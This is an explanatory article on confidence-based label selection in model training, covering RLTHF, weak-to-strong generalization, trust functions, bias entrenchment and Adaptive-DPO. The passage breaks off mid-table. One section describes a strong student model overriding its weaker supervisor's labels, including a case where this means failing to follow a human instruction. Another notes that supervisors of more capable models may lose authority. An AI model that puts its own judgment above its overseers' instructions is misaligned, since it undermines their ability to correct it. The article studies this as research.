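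GPT-5 did these checks with access to the correct answers, and no people took part. Agreement between attempts is also a better guide on maths problems than it would be on matters of taste. A model that picks the short answer eight times out of eight has a stable preference, but people may not share it.

RLTHF has GPT-4o label every preference pair, trains a reward model on those labels, and ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. It keeps the labels with the strongest agreement and flips those with strong disagreement without human review. People label the pairs next to the cut-off for flipping, and each of their labels counts several times in the next round of training. RLTHF leaves many of the pairs between the kept and flipped groups out of the early rounds, because GPT-4o's labels there are little better than chance and checking them all would cost too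 much.

With human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose to 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's own labels. On TL;DR, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7% of the data. A language model trained on the resulting HH-RLHF labels beat its starting version in 58.1% of comparisons, compared with 55.7% for one trained on a full set of human labels.

However, Xu and colleagues edited the "human" labels before the experiment. They trained a reward model on all of the datasets' published labels and flipped the ones it disagreed with, which reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They then used the edited labels both as the human annotations and as the truth for scoring accuracy. The 6% therefore leaves out the full set of human labels used to produce the edited ones. The edit also removed much of the disagreement that is hardest for a reward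 model to predict, and in the 70/30 case it would probably have reversed the 30 labels.

Xu and colleagues defend the edit by noting that a language model trained on the edited HH-RLHF labels won 55.7% of its comparisons, while one trained on the original labels won 51.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged those comparisons, so the result is better evidence about average quality than about whether the reversed labels were mistakes. RLTHF shows that a few well-chosen labels can recover a reward model's approximation of human preferences, but it doesn't show how many would be needed to recover the preferences themselves.

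In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) apply a similar scheme, PrefVLM, to simulated robots. A vision-language model, which matches images to text, compares two clips of a robot with a written description of the task and labels the better one. The gate then computes $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that a separate reward model gives to that label. This value is 0.2 for a probability of 0.8, 1.2 for 0.3 and 3.9 for 0.02. The method keeps the label if the value is below a lower threshold and flips it if the value is above an upper threshold. People label a random sample of the pairs in between. Ghosh and colleagues report success rates on five manipulation tasks at least comparable to earlier methods, with up to half as many human labels.

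RLTHF and PrefVLM both reverse labels where two models conflict most sharply, without asking a person. The reversed labels came from a model, so this doesn't overrule any person's judgment. But CoAct's results are a good reason to have people check some of the confident cases too.

### The confidence loss

In weak-to-strong training, the student can hold to its own answer against a supervisor's label. Burns and colleagues' supervisors were small models that had learned each task from correct labels. For comparison with each student, they also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the best it could do. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how close the student came:

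$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copies its supervisor gets 0%, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

Even with ordinary training, students nearly always did better than their supervisors. Across 22 language tasks with right answers, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. On the only task based on human preferences, which used the data OpenAI trained ChatGPT's reward models on, students usually recovered only about 10%.

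Students also copied mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. The confidence loss is meant to prevent this. With the same symbols as before, but with the threshold $t$ written out, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \tilde{y}) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)), \qquad \hat{f}_t(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

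The first term penalises the student for departing from the supervisor's label. The second turns the student's own prediction into a definite yes or no and penalises the difference between the two. The weight $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students, and to 0.5 for the others, over the first fifth of training, so the student learns mostly from the supervisor early on.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. The student's answer rounds to 1. At $\gamma = 0.75$, the first term is $0.25 \times 1.19 = 0.30$ and the second is $0.75 \times 0.22 = 0.17$. Together they amount to training towards the blended target:

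$$0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$$

The student's confidence in yes is 0.8, so training raises it slightly, even though the supervisor rejected that answer. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less confident but still answers yes. At $\gamma = 0$ the target is 0.3, so its answer changes to no. The student keeps its answer whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.29.

Burns and colleagues reset the threshold for every batch so that exactly half the student's predictions count as yes, because they had balanced the tasks to have equal numbers of yes and no answers. Whether a prediction counts as yes therefore depends partly on the other examples in the batch. If the student leans towards yes on most of a batch, the threshold might be 0.85. The student's 0.8 would then round to 0, the target would be 0.075, and the loss would push the student towards no harder than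 the supervisor's label alone would. Balancing each batch this way made little difference for most models and datasets, but it helped a lot in a few cases.

The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Students trained with it agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. But the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it helped little or did harm on some datasets, including some where larger models did worse even with correct labels. On the ChatGPT preference data, a different method added 10 to 20 points of PGR by training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the preference labels.

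Later tests of the loss on smaller models found modest effects. EleutherAI used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 8B. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant ($p = 0.135$). This is consistent with the original result, since Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect at those sizes. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that the loss slightly improved students from the small GPT-2 family on pairs of more and less harmless responses.

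### Learning when to trust each side

The confidence loss applies the same weight to every example, however likely the student is to get it right. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* instead trains a classifier to predict whether the student can answer a question correctly. The team trained the classifier on science questions from the ARC dataset, each marked by whether the student had answered it correctly. On a new task, the student trains on its own label if the classifier gives it a probability above 0.8 of being right. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

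The table gives the PGR on three question-answering tasks, with Qwen-14B as the student.

| Task | Supervisor | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 21% | 21% | 45% |

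The selective method did best in every row, although it recovered less than half the gap in four of the six. The method also depends on how well the classifier works on unfamiliar tasks. When trained on ARC alone, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ, which is also about science. On GSM8K's maths problems it scored 0.48, so a developer who moved the gate from science to maths would be choosing between student and supervisor more or less at random.

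In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use the supervisor's internal activations, rather than the student's, to judge which answers to trust. They train a small network to estimate, from those activations as the supervisor finishes an answer, the probability that the answer is correct. The student then trains only on the highest-scoring answers. Like the selective method, this method requires some correct labels. For the knowledge questions, the network learned from one labelled benchmark, and the team applied it to five others in the same multiple-choice format. For chess, it learned from other puzzles in the same collection.

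The table shows the accuracy of some of the students, in percent. Every training method used the same number of examples. The confidence filter keeps the answers that the supervisor assigned the highest probability.

| Task and student | Untrained | Random weak labels | Confidence filter | Trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
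| Knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition maths, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The trust function beat the supervisor's stated confidence in all five rows, and in most of them it came close to correct labels or did better, with OLMo2-13B on chess the clear exception. Across their experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the network worked less well when the task format changed, such as from multiple choice to chess.

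Uzunoğlu and colleagues report how much of the improvement from correct labels each method recovers, starting from the untrained student. PGR starts from the supervisor instead, so percentages from the two lines of work can't be compared directly. OLMo2-13B's supervisor scored 43.1% on the knowledge questions. By the PGR formula, the untrained student would already have recovered 81% of the gap, because it was a better model than its supervisor. By their measure, random weak labels recovered 12% and the trust function 96%. On chess, the same student scored 0% before training and its supervisor scored 28.5%, so PGR gives the trust function a lower figure, 50% compared with 76% by their measure.

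Uzunoğlu and colleagues also offer a way to set a threshold without assuming that the scores are calibrated. A developer takes a small set of correctly labelled examples from the new task and, for a candidate threshold, counts the share of wrong labels $\hat{r}$ among the $n$ examples above it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate is no higher than

$$U = \hat{r} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

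The developer picks the lowest threshold for which $U$ stays within a target. With 500 examples above the threshold and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term of $U$ is 0.055, so a target of 10% requires an observed error rate of 4.5% or less. In the team's test, a 10% target led to a threshold of 0.895, which kept 16% of the labels. The guarantee holds for one threshold chosen in advance, and it weakens if the developer tries many and picks the best.

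### Correcting an error or rejecting an instruction

A student can only improve on its supervisor by disagreeing with it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit on how much it can gain:

$$\bigl|E_{\text{student}} - E_{\text{supervisor}}\bigr| \le C\sqrt{D}$$

Here each $E$ measures how far a model's predictions are from the truth, $D$ measures how far the student's predictions are from the supervisor's, and $C$ is a constant. Ordinary training on weak labels is meant to make $D$ small, and the smaller $D$ is, the less the student can improve on its supervisor. The same limit applies to how much worse the student can become, so a large $D$ allows it to be much better than its supervisor or much worse.

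They prove a similar result for calibration. On tasks with two options, the student's expected calibration error can differ from the supervisor's by at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$, which is 0.10 when $D = 0.01$ and 0.31 when $D = 0.1$. A student that closely copies a poorly calibrated supervisor will therefore be poorly calibrated too, but the bound is too loose to guarantee much about a student that departs from its supervisor. In Yao and colleagues' experiments on harmlessness preferences, larger students tended to have larger calibration errors, which is a problem for any gate that relies on a strong student's confidence.

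With two options, simple arithmetic shows what decides whether disagreement helps. If student and supervisor disagree on a share $d$ of cases, and the student is right in a share $q$ of those, then

$$\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy} = d(2q-1)$$

If the student and supervisor disagree on 20% of cases and the student is right in 80% of those, it gains 12 percentage points. If it is right in only 40%, it loses 4. A developer can measure $d$ by comparing the two sets of answers, but measuring $q$ requires knowing the correct answers.

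The GPT-2 rows in the selective method's results show that a student trained with the confidence loss can end up more or less accurate than its supervisor. On SciQ, the student reached 82.2% accuracy and the supervisor 64.7%, so the student was right in most of their disagreements. On BoolQ, the student reached 62.2% and the supervisor 64.9%, so the supervisor was right more often. The student, the loss and the kind of supervisor were the same. Without the answer key, a developer would have seen a strong model confidently disagreeing with a weak one in both cases.

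The same problem arises when the supervisor is a person giving an instruction. Suppose a tutoring company's reviewers prefer detailed answers because the company's users are beginners, but the student model already strongly favours short ones. In the worked example above, let "yes" mean that the short answer is better. The reviewers' 0.3 now correctly reflects what the company wants, and the student's 0.8 is a failure to follow it. The loss can't distinguish this from a case where the student corrects its supervisor's mistake, because its inputs are identical in both.

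Burns and colleagues say they checked their methods against true labels many times during development, though they held back their largest model and about half the language tasks. EleutherAI concludes that even when a model generalises as intended, someone has to verify that it has, using a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. People who supervise a model more capable than themselves may not have such a signal, which affects how much authority they keep.

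The official solutions in a dataset can be wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used Stockfish, a very strong chess program, to compare the official solutions with moves that their filter had kept although the dataset marked them as mistakes. Stockfish often rated the supposed mistake as the better move. When they replaced the kept moves with the official ones, the largest student's accuracy fell slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%. Stockfish could settle these disagreements because a chess position has better and worse moves whoever is playing, but there is no equivalent for deciding between a short answer and a detailed one.

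## Whether confidence-based selection entrenches a model's biases

When a model's own predictions become training data, its weaknesses can carry over into the next model. The charge that confidence gates entrench bias has four premises:

1. A model is more confident about the kinds of cases that were plentiful in its training data.
2. A gate that keeps confident labels therefore passes more of those cases.
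3. Retraining on them makes the model even more confident about them.
4. Errors on other kinds of cases persist, because few of those cases get through.

### The loop in numbers

Suppose a model labels a pool of 900 cases from group A and 100 from group B, where the groups might be dialects, subjects or kinds of user. If 80% of the A cases and 20% of the B cases pass the confidence threshold, 720 A cases and 20 B cases enter the training data. B's share falls from 10% of the pool to 2.7% of the accepted labels.

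If 97% of the accepted A labels and 60% of the accepted B labels are right, the whole set is 96% accurate. A developer who checks only the overall figure will think the data are clean, although 8 of the 20 labels for B are wrong.

Selection creates a feedback loop, with B's share falling each round, only if retraining pushes the pass rates further apart, so the charge depends heavily on the third premise. If the rates moved to 90% for A and 10% for B, B's share of the labels accepted from a fresh pool would be 1.2%. If the rates stay the same and the next pool has the same mix, B's share stays at 2.7%. The share partly recovers if the developer goes back to the leftover cases instead. The second round then passes 144 of the remaining 180 A cases and 16 of the remaining 80 B cases, which brings B to 4% of all accepted labels.

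### Scarce data and confidence

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) provides a direct test of the first two premises, using photographs of celebrities. The researchers knew everyone's hair colour but had gender labels for only a few hundred photos, so they trained a model to predict the rest. Blond men made up 0.83% of the photos without gender labels, but 0.68% of those whose predicted label passed a fixed confidence threshold. Selection therefore reduced their share, though by much less than in the worked example. Nam and colleagues explain that a larger group contributes more training updates, so the model's confidence about it rises sooner.

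The threshold also let through photos that the model had confidently mislabelled. By their counts, it passed 15,344 photos as blond women, but the set contained only 15,240, so at least 104 of the photos it passed must have shown blond men.

Scarce data can produce confident errors as well as low confidence. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested confidence thresholds on five datasets where a misleading cue usually predicts the answer. In chest X-rays, for example, a model can learn to look for the tube that treats fluid around the lungs, and then miss untreated patients. Stricter thresholds raised average accuracy on all five datasets. But on one, the more confident the model was about the worst-served group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On a different dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, keeping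 the most confident half of the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

Jones and colleagues also trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before applying a threshold. A stricter threshold then helped all groups, so in the other models it had mostly been magnifying an existing gap in accuracy between groups.

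Odonnat, Feofanov and Redko (2024), in *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training*, note that a network's usual confidence scores become especially inflated when the labelled examples are an unrepresentative sample. They replace those scores with the agreement among five small classifiers, which they train to fit the labelled data but to differ as much as possible elsewhere. To measure agreement between each pair of classifiers, they multiply the two probabilities for each option and add up the results. If both classifiers give two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the pair scores 0.82. If one classifier reverses those probabilities, the pair scores 0.18. This method improved self-training on biased samples, though the five classifiers still share their underlying features.

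### What retraining does to confidence

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had a 1.7-billion-parameter language model answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Their main experiment had no confidence gate. Accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the correction that had made the starting model's confidence match its accuracy left the final model's confidence 4.9 points too high. On the 20% of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. A gate would be most likely to pass these cases.

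Self-training doesn't have to raise confidence. Sumit and colleagues point out that the expected update is zero if the answers are exact random samples from the model's own distribution. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model samples the first with probability $p$. Training on that answer raises its score relative to the other's in proportion to $1-p$. The model samples the second answer with probability $1-p$, and training on it lowers the first answer's relative score in proportion to $p$. The average change is proportional to $p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0$.

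Sumit and colleagues traced most of the sharpening to training twice on each answer, and the rest to a common sampling setting that excludes unlikely words. In a single run without either, the model's uncertainty about its own answers stayed flat.

A confidence gate usually violates the condition in another way, because a pseudo-label is always the model's more likely answer rather than a sampled one. When Sumit and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the answers, overconfidence did get worse, but this was also a single run.

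Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that reward a model for being confident or for agreeing with its other answers. Their analysis shows that these rewards strengthen whatever the model already favours. This helps the model if the answers it is initially confident in tend to be right, and harms it otherwise. In their experiments, performance typically rose and then fell, although training on small datasets avoided the decline.

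These results support the third premise for common training methods but don't compare groups. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*. They had a model solve visual maths problems and trained it only on the solutions that reached the correct answer. The original problems were spread fairly evenly over five difficulty levels, but the easiest level supplied 51% of the kept solutions and the hardest almost none. Over five rounds, problems the model could already solve every time took up a growing share. The filter used an answer key rather than confidence, so even a filter that lets through no wrong answers can narrow the training data.

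### "The Rich Get Richer"

The best-known evidence for the fourth premise comes from Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*. They measured how much each group gains from semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled examples to a small labelled set. Their benefit ratio for a group is

$$\mathrm{BR} = \frac{a_{\text{semi}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}$$

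where $a_{\text{baseline}}$ is the group's accuracy after training on the labelled examples alone, $a_{\text{semi}}$ the accuracy after adding the unlabelled ones, and $a_{\text{ideal}}$ the accuracy if every example had a correct label. If a group improves from 60% to 75% and could have reached 80%, its ratio is 0.75. A negative ratio means that the extra data made the model worse for that group.

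Zhu and colleagues tested three methods on two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and three text datasets (Yahoo! Answers, AG News and Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic). Groups with higher baseline accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios, even when all the groups were the same size. A group can therefore benefit less because it was harder for the model at the start, even if its data isn't scarce.

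They also proved an upper limit on a group's error after one round of pseudo-labelling:

$$\text{error} \le \eta\,\frac{N_U}{N} + P(\tilde{Y} \ne \tilde{Y}^*) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the baseline error, meaning the error of the model trained only on labelled examples, and $N_U$ of the $N$ examples are unlabelled. The middle term is zero if every pseudo-label is a definite answer, and the last term shrinks with more data. The limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. If 90% of the examples are unlabelled, the first term is 0.09 for a group with a baseline error of 10% and 0.36 for a group with a baseline error of 40%. The upper limit doesn't determine the real gap between the groups, but it shows why the baseline error matters most.

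The Jigsaw results show how this can affect people. The table gives benefit ratios in percent, first with 400 labelled comments in their original mix, then with 800 comments balanced across all groups.

| People mentioned | Toxic, original mix | Non-toxic, original mix | Toxic, balanced | Non-toxic, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 24.7 | 27.3 | 13.0 | 3.9 |
| Black | 21.8 | −8.3 | 25.0 | 10.7 |
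| Latino | 28.2 | −13.8 | 7.7 | 16.7 |
| White | −9.6 | 29.5 | 24.0 | 20.0 |

With the original mix, the model got better at recognising toxic comments that mention Black or Latino people and worse at recognising harmless ones. The reverse happened for comments that mention white people. We would expect this pattern if the pseudo-labels had strengthened an association between certain groups and toxicity. Balancing the groups without adding labels still left one negative ratio, so the extra labels probably helped too. Several of the balanced ratios equal simple fractions such as 1/4, 1/6 and 1/13, so they may depend on very few comments.

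Later work partly confirms the pattern. *DeCrisisMB* (2023) found that pseudo-labels for tweets about disasters became increasingly concentrated in the leading categories. But *Enhancing CLIP with CLIP* (2023) reports a "Robin Hood effect" in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Training CLIP on its own pseudo-labels raised accuracy on its weakest classes by an average of 23 points and lowered it on the strongest by 0.3. One approach in the same experiments still favoured the strong classes, so the outcome depends on the method as well as the starting model.

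### Fewer label errors, less representative data

Selecting confident labels can make a dataset less representative even when it removes errors. In *Rethinking Self-training for Semi-supervised Landmark Detection*, Jin, Che and Chen (2024) trained models to locate points on faces, such as the corners of the mouth. The confident pseudo-labels contained fewer errors than the full set, but their distribution was much further from that of the true positions in the unlabelled photos. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, was 1.69 for the confident pseudo-labels and 0.45 for the full set.

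With the threshold removed, a model trained in the ordinary way on every pseudo-label did worse than one trained on selected labels, and its labels started to get worse after two rounds. Jin, Che and Chen instead use all the pseudo-labels for preliminary training, then train on coarse positions before finer ones.

Thresholds can also hide a bias from someone trying to measure it. Suppose an auditor wants to know how much an outcome differs between two groups, but has to infer who belongs to which from a classifier's probabilities. Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, shows that turning each probability into a yes or no multiplies the estimated difference by

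$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_{\text{hard}}\,a_{\text{soft}}]}{\mathbb{E}[a_{\text{hard}}^2]}$$

where $a_{\text{soft}}$ is the part of the probability that control variables such as age don't explain, and $a_{\text{hard}}$ is the same part of the yes-or-no label. In simulations with well-calibrated probabilities, $\kappa$ was 0.25 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.15 at 0.95. A true difference of 10 points would look like 2.5 or 1.5.

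Dropping the uncertain cases was worse at strict thresholds. Keeping only cases where the classifier was more than 95% sure either way left an average of 57 out of 3,000 and made the squared error 456 times as large as when Kurbucz used the classifier's probabilities directly.

The loss depends on the classifier. On a public dataset about income and education, yes-or-no labels preserved about 92% of the difference. The analysis covers only one round, so it doesn't show whether the distortion grows.

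### When active learning corrects the imbalance

Active learning reverses the second premise. In the worked example, the threshold rejects 180 A cases and 80 B cases. If the developer has people label those 260 cases, 31% of the new labels will be for group B. A random sample of the same size would include about 26 B cases, or 10%.

*A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) explains that classes are often more evenly mixed near a model's decision boundary, so choosing uncertain cases gives rare classes more weight. *Bayesian active learning for production, a systematic study and a reusable library* (2020) tested uncertainty-based selection on CIFAR-100 after removing 75% of the images from some classes. The more classes it reduced, the greater the method's advantage over random sampling.

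But active learning won't find the B cases that the model gets wrong with confidence. In the worked example, 8 wrong B labels pass the threshold, and nobody checks them. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested a severe version of this problem. Their classifier had to find hate speech against any religious group, and such hate speech made up 1.3% of the social media comments in the set. It started with 50 examples of hate speech, all against Muslims, and 50 comments from outside the target class. Each selection rule then chose 1,000 more comments for labelling.

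They ran a similar test on news articles, where the classifier had to find both world news and sports but started with examples of world news only. The table shows how much of the missing part of each target class the final classifiers found.

| Selection rule | Hate speech against other religions | Sports articles |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability closest to 0.5 | 2% | 90% |
| Disagreement between randomly altered copies of the model | 9% | 87% |
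| Random | 17% | 56% |
| Least like the labelled examples | 55% | 91% |

Selecting uncertain cases easily fixed the initial bias on the news articles, but it did worse than random sampling on hate speech. Silcock and Löwe attribute this to the classifier confidently putting hate speech against other religions outside the target class, so the rule rarely selected it for labeling. Measuring disagreement, which should capture epistemic uncertainty, barely helped.

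The most successful rule trains a second model to distinguish labelled from unlabelled comments, then picks the comments that model rates most likely to be unlabelled. It doesn't use the classifier's predicted probabilities. The rule selected 101 comments from the target class, and 94 of them were about religions missing from the starting examples. Even so, every final classifier was wrong about more than four in five of the comments it flagged.

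The risk is highest early in training. *Minority Class Oriented Active Learning for Imbalanced Datasets* (2022) points out that a model's uncertainty is least reliable then, because it has trained on too few examples of each class. A developer who starts with a random or deliberately varied batch of labeled examples has a better chance of finding gaps in what the model has learned.

Active learning also fails if the pool lacks the relevant cases. If every candidate response to a prompt is short, no selection rule can reveal that some people want detail. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) describes preference datasets as having little data on uncommon responses and being skewed by who takes part. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which studies how reward models treat African American Language, adds that developers disclose little about who annotates most of these datasets. Fixing these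 gaps requires collecting different prompts or responses, or recruiting different annotators.

### Group-specific thresholds

Developers who keep confident labels can set a separate confidence threshold for each group. Nam and colleagues first fix a threshold for the smallest group and count its labelled cases together with the pseudo-labels that pass. They then adjust the other groups' thresholds until each group contributes about the same number.

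In the worked example, this would keep 20 cases from each group, or 40 in all instead of 740, not counting any cases that already have labels. A developer who wanted to preserve the pool's 9:1 ratio could keep 180 A cases and 20 B cases. Balancing the groups therefore discards a lot of data unless the model can confidently label more of the smaller group.

In the celebrity photos, the rule raised blond men's share of the training data from 0.68% to 29.5%. The model's accuracy at predicting their gender rose from 67.8% to 75.7%, while accuracy for the other three combinations of hair colour and gender fell by about 4 to 9 points. Nam and colleagues accepted these losses in accuracy because they wanted the gender labels to train a hair-colour classifier that worked well for every group. That classifier was 86.7% accurate on the group it got wrong most often, compared with 47.2% after ordinary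 training.

The method needs a definition of the groups and some examples whose group is known. Nam and colleagues managed with very few, including eight blond men. But someone still had to know to check hair colour and gender, and a bias involving some other characteristic would go unnoticed.

Using equal numbers of pseudo-labels from each group doesn't make the labels correct. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) balanced pseudo-labels across racial groups when training a model to classify faces by gender. This generally improved accuracy and fairness, but it widened the gap between East Asian men and women, apparently because the starting model had already learned misleading features.

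### Evidence from preference data

There is little direct evidence on this question from training language models on preferences, but reward models do have biases that confidence-based selection could entrench. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found persistent problems with length, flattery and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested for biases such as favouring structure and jargon, and found that models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models poorly match the opinions of several demographic groups. These studies measured existing bias. To test whether confidence-based selection entrenches it, a study would have to compare each group's results before and after several rounds of selection.

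The closest evidence on repeated rounds is *CREAM* (2024), which studies language models that train on their own judgments of their responses. Overconfident judgments led to a build-up of unreliable preference data, particularly in small models, but this finding concerns general performance rather than particular groups. For active learning, Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify biases in prompts, annotators or judges. Zhou and Biyik also tested their method on simulated control tasks with preferences from many crowdworkers. Active selection did no better than random sampling, either for their method or for those they compared it with.

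A model's bias can also be useful for selecting data. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) takes preference labels from a cultural minority and keeps only the ones that a general reward model gets wrong, which is the opposite of the usual cleaning rule. This leaves between a third and a half of the data, concentrated on what the general model hasn't learned.

However, the filter also concentrates mistakes. Suppose the general model agrees with two-thirds of the group's real preferences, and 100 of 1,000 labels are accidentally reversed. The filter keeps the labels that the model contradicts, which include 300 of the 900 correct labels and about 67 of the reversed ones, because the model contradicts a reversed label whenever it agrees with the real preference. The error rate rises from 10% to 18%, so a developer who uses this filter to recover a minority's preferences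 has more reason than usual to ask the same annotators again.

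## Whether confidence-based selection hides minority judgments

Minority judgments can disappear even when the model correctly predicts what most people prefer, unlike entrenched bias, which comes from a model that is wrong about some kinds of case. Suppose the 70/30 case grows to 1,000 labels, 700 for the short answer and 300 for the detailed one, either all on one pair or one each on 1,000 similar pairs. A reward model that predicts "short" agrees with the majority, and the other 300 labels all contradict its prediction.

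### The arithmetic of deleted dissent

If a gate multiplies the weight of the 300 contradicting labels by $w$, the prediction that best fits the data is

$$P(\text{short preferred}) = \frac{700}{700 + 300w}$$

| Treatment of the 300 labels | Prediction | Reward gap | Average loss on all 1,000 labels | Average loss on the 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Half weight | 0.82 | 1.54 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
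| Deleted | 1.00 | No limit | No limit | 0 |

Halving the weight adds 0.69 to the reward gap whatever the original split, so the gate widens the gap by the same amount for a 55/45 pair as for a 95/5 pair.

A developer who tests the model on the cleaned data will see the share of labels that match its answer rise from 70% to 100%, but only because the labels that didn't match are gone. On all 1,000 labels, the model's answer still matches 70% under every treatment, and its loss gets worse. Calibration is misleading in the same way. A model that gives the short answer a probability of 0.99 is almost perfectly calibrated on the 700 remaining labels, but 29 points overconfident on the full set.

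Repeating the process makes this worse. Suppose a gate weights each label by the probability the model gave it, and the model retrains on the same 1,000 labels each round. Its prediction rises from 0.70 to 0.84, then to 0.93 and 0.97.

Keeping all the labels doesn't guarantee that a language model will ever write the detailed answer. If the starting model writes both answers equally often, the reinforcement learning objective described earlier makes the short answer $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the detailed one. The trained model then writes the short answer 70% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. But a developer who has kept the 300 labels can still find out that many people wanted the detailed answer.

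### Adaptive-DPO

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, designed a gate specifically for minority labels. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, trains image generators on people's choices between two images and gives less weight to choices that look unusual. They recognise that some of these choices are mistakes and others are "valid but niche preferences". In one example, the prompt asks for a fantasy illustration of a girl who used to be a cat. The dataset's label favours one image, but 18 of the 25 people the team asked preferred the other, so the label records the minority's choice in a split very close to the 70/30 case.

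The method starts from $\ell$, the DPO reward gap between the chosen and rejected images before multiplication by $\beta$. It calculates $\ell$ for $M$ versions of the model, namely the current one and running averages of its past weights. Two terms follow:

$$c = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \sigma(\rho\,\ell_m), \qquad s = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m} (\ell_m - \bar{\ell})^2$$

Here $\rho$ is a scaling constant, which the team set to 15. They call $c$ "intra-annotator confidence" and $s$ "inter-annotator stability", but neither uses any information about annotators. A high $c$ means that the versions of the model contradict the label, and a high $s$ means that their predictions vary. The weight of a label is then

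$$W = \frac{1}{1 + k_1\, s\, c}$$

with $k_1 = 10$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and $k_1 = 1$ for the larger SDXL.

If $k_1 = 10$, $s = 0.2$, and the model favours the short answer strongly enough that $c = 0.9$ for the 300 labels and 0.1 for the 700, the weights are 0.36 and 0.83. This moves the prediction from 0.70 to 0.84. Because $c$ and $s$ are multiplied, a label that all versions contradict to the same degree keeps its full weight. The method mainly discounts labels that the versions contradict to varying degrees.

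Adaptive-DPO also requires a larger gap on pairs where $s \times c$ is small, but this made little difference. The table shows scores on one set of test prompts from ImageReward, a model trained to predict which images people prefer.

| Training | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Robust-DPO, designed for noisy labels | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen images only | 0.31 | 0.59 |
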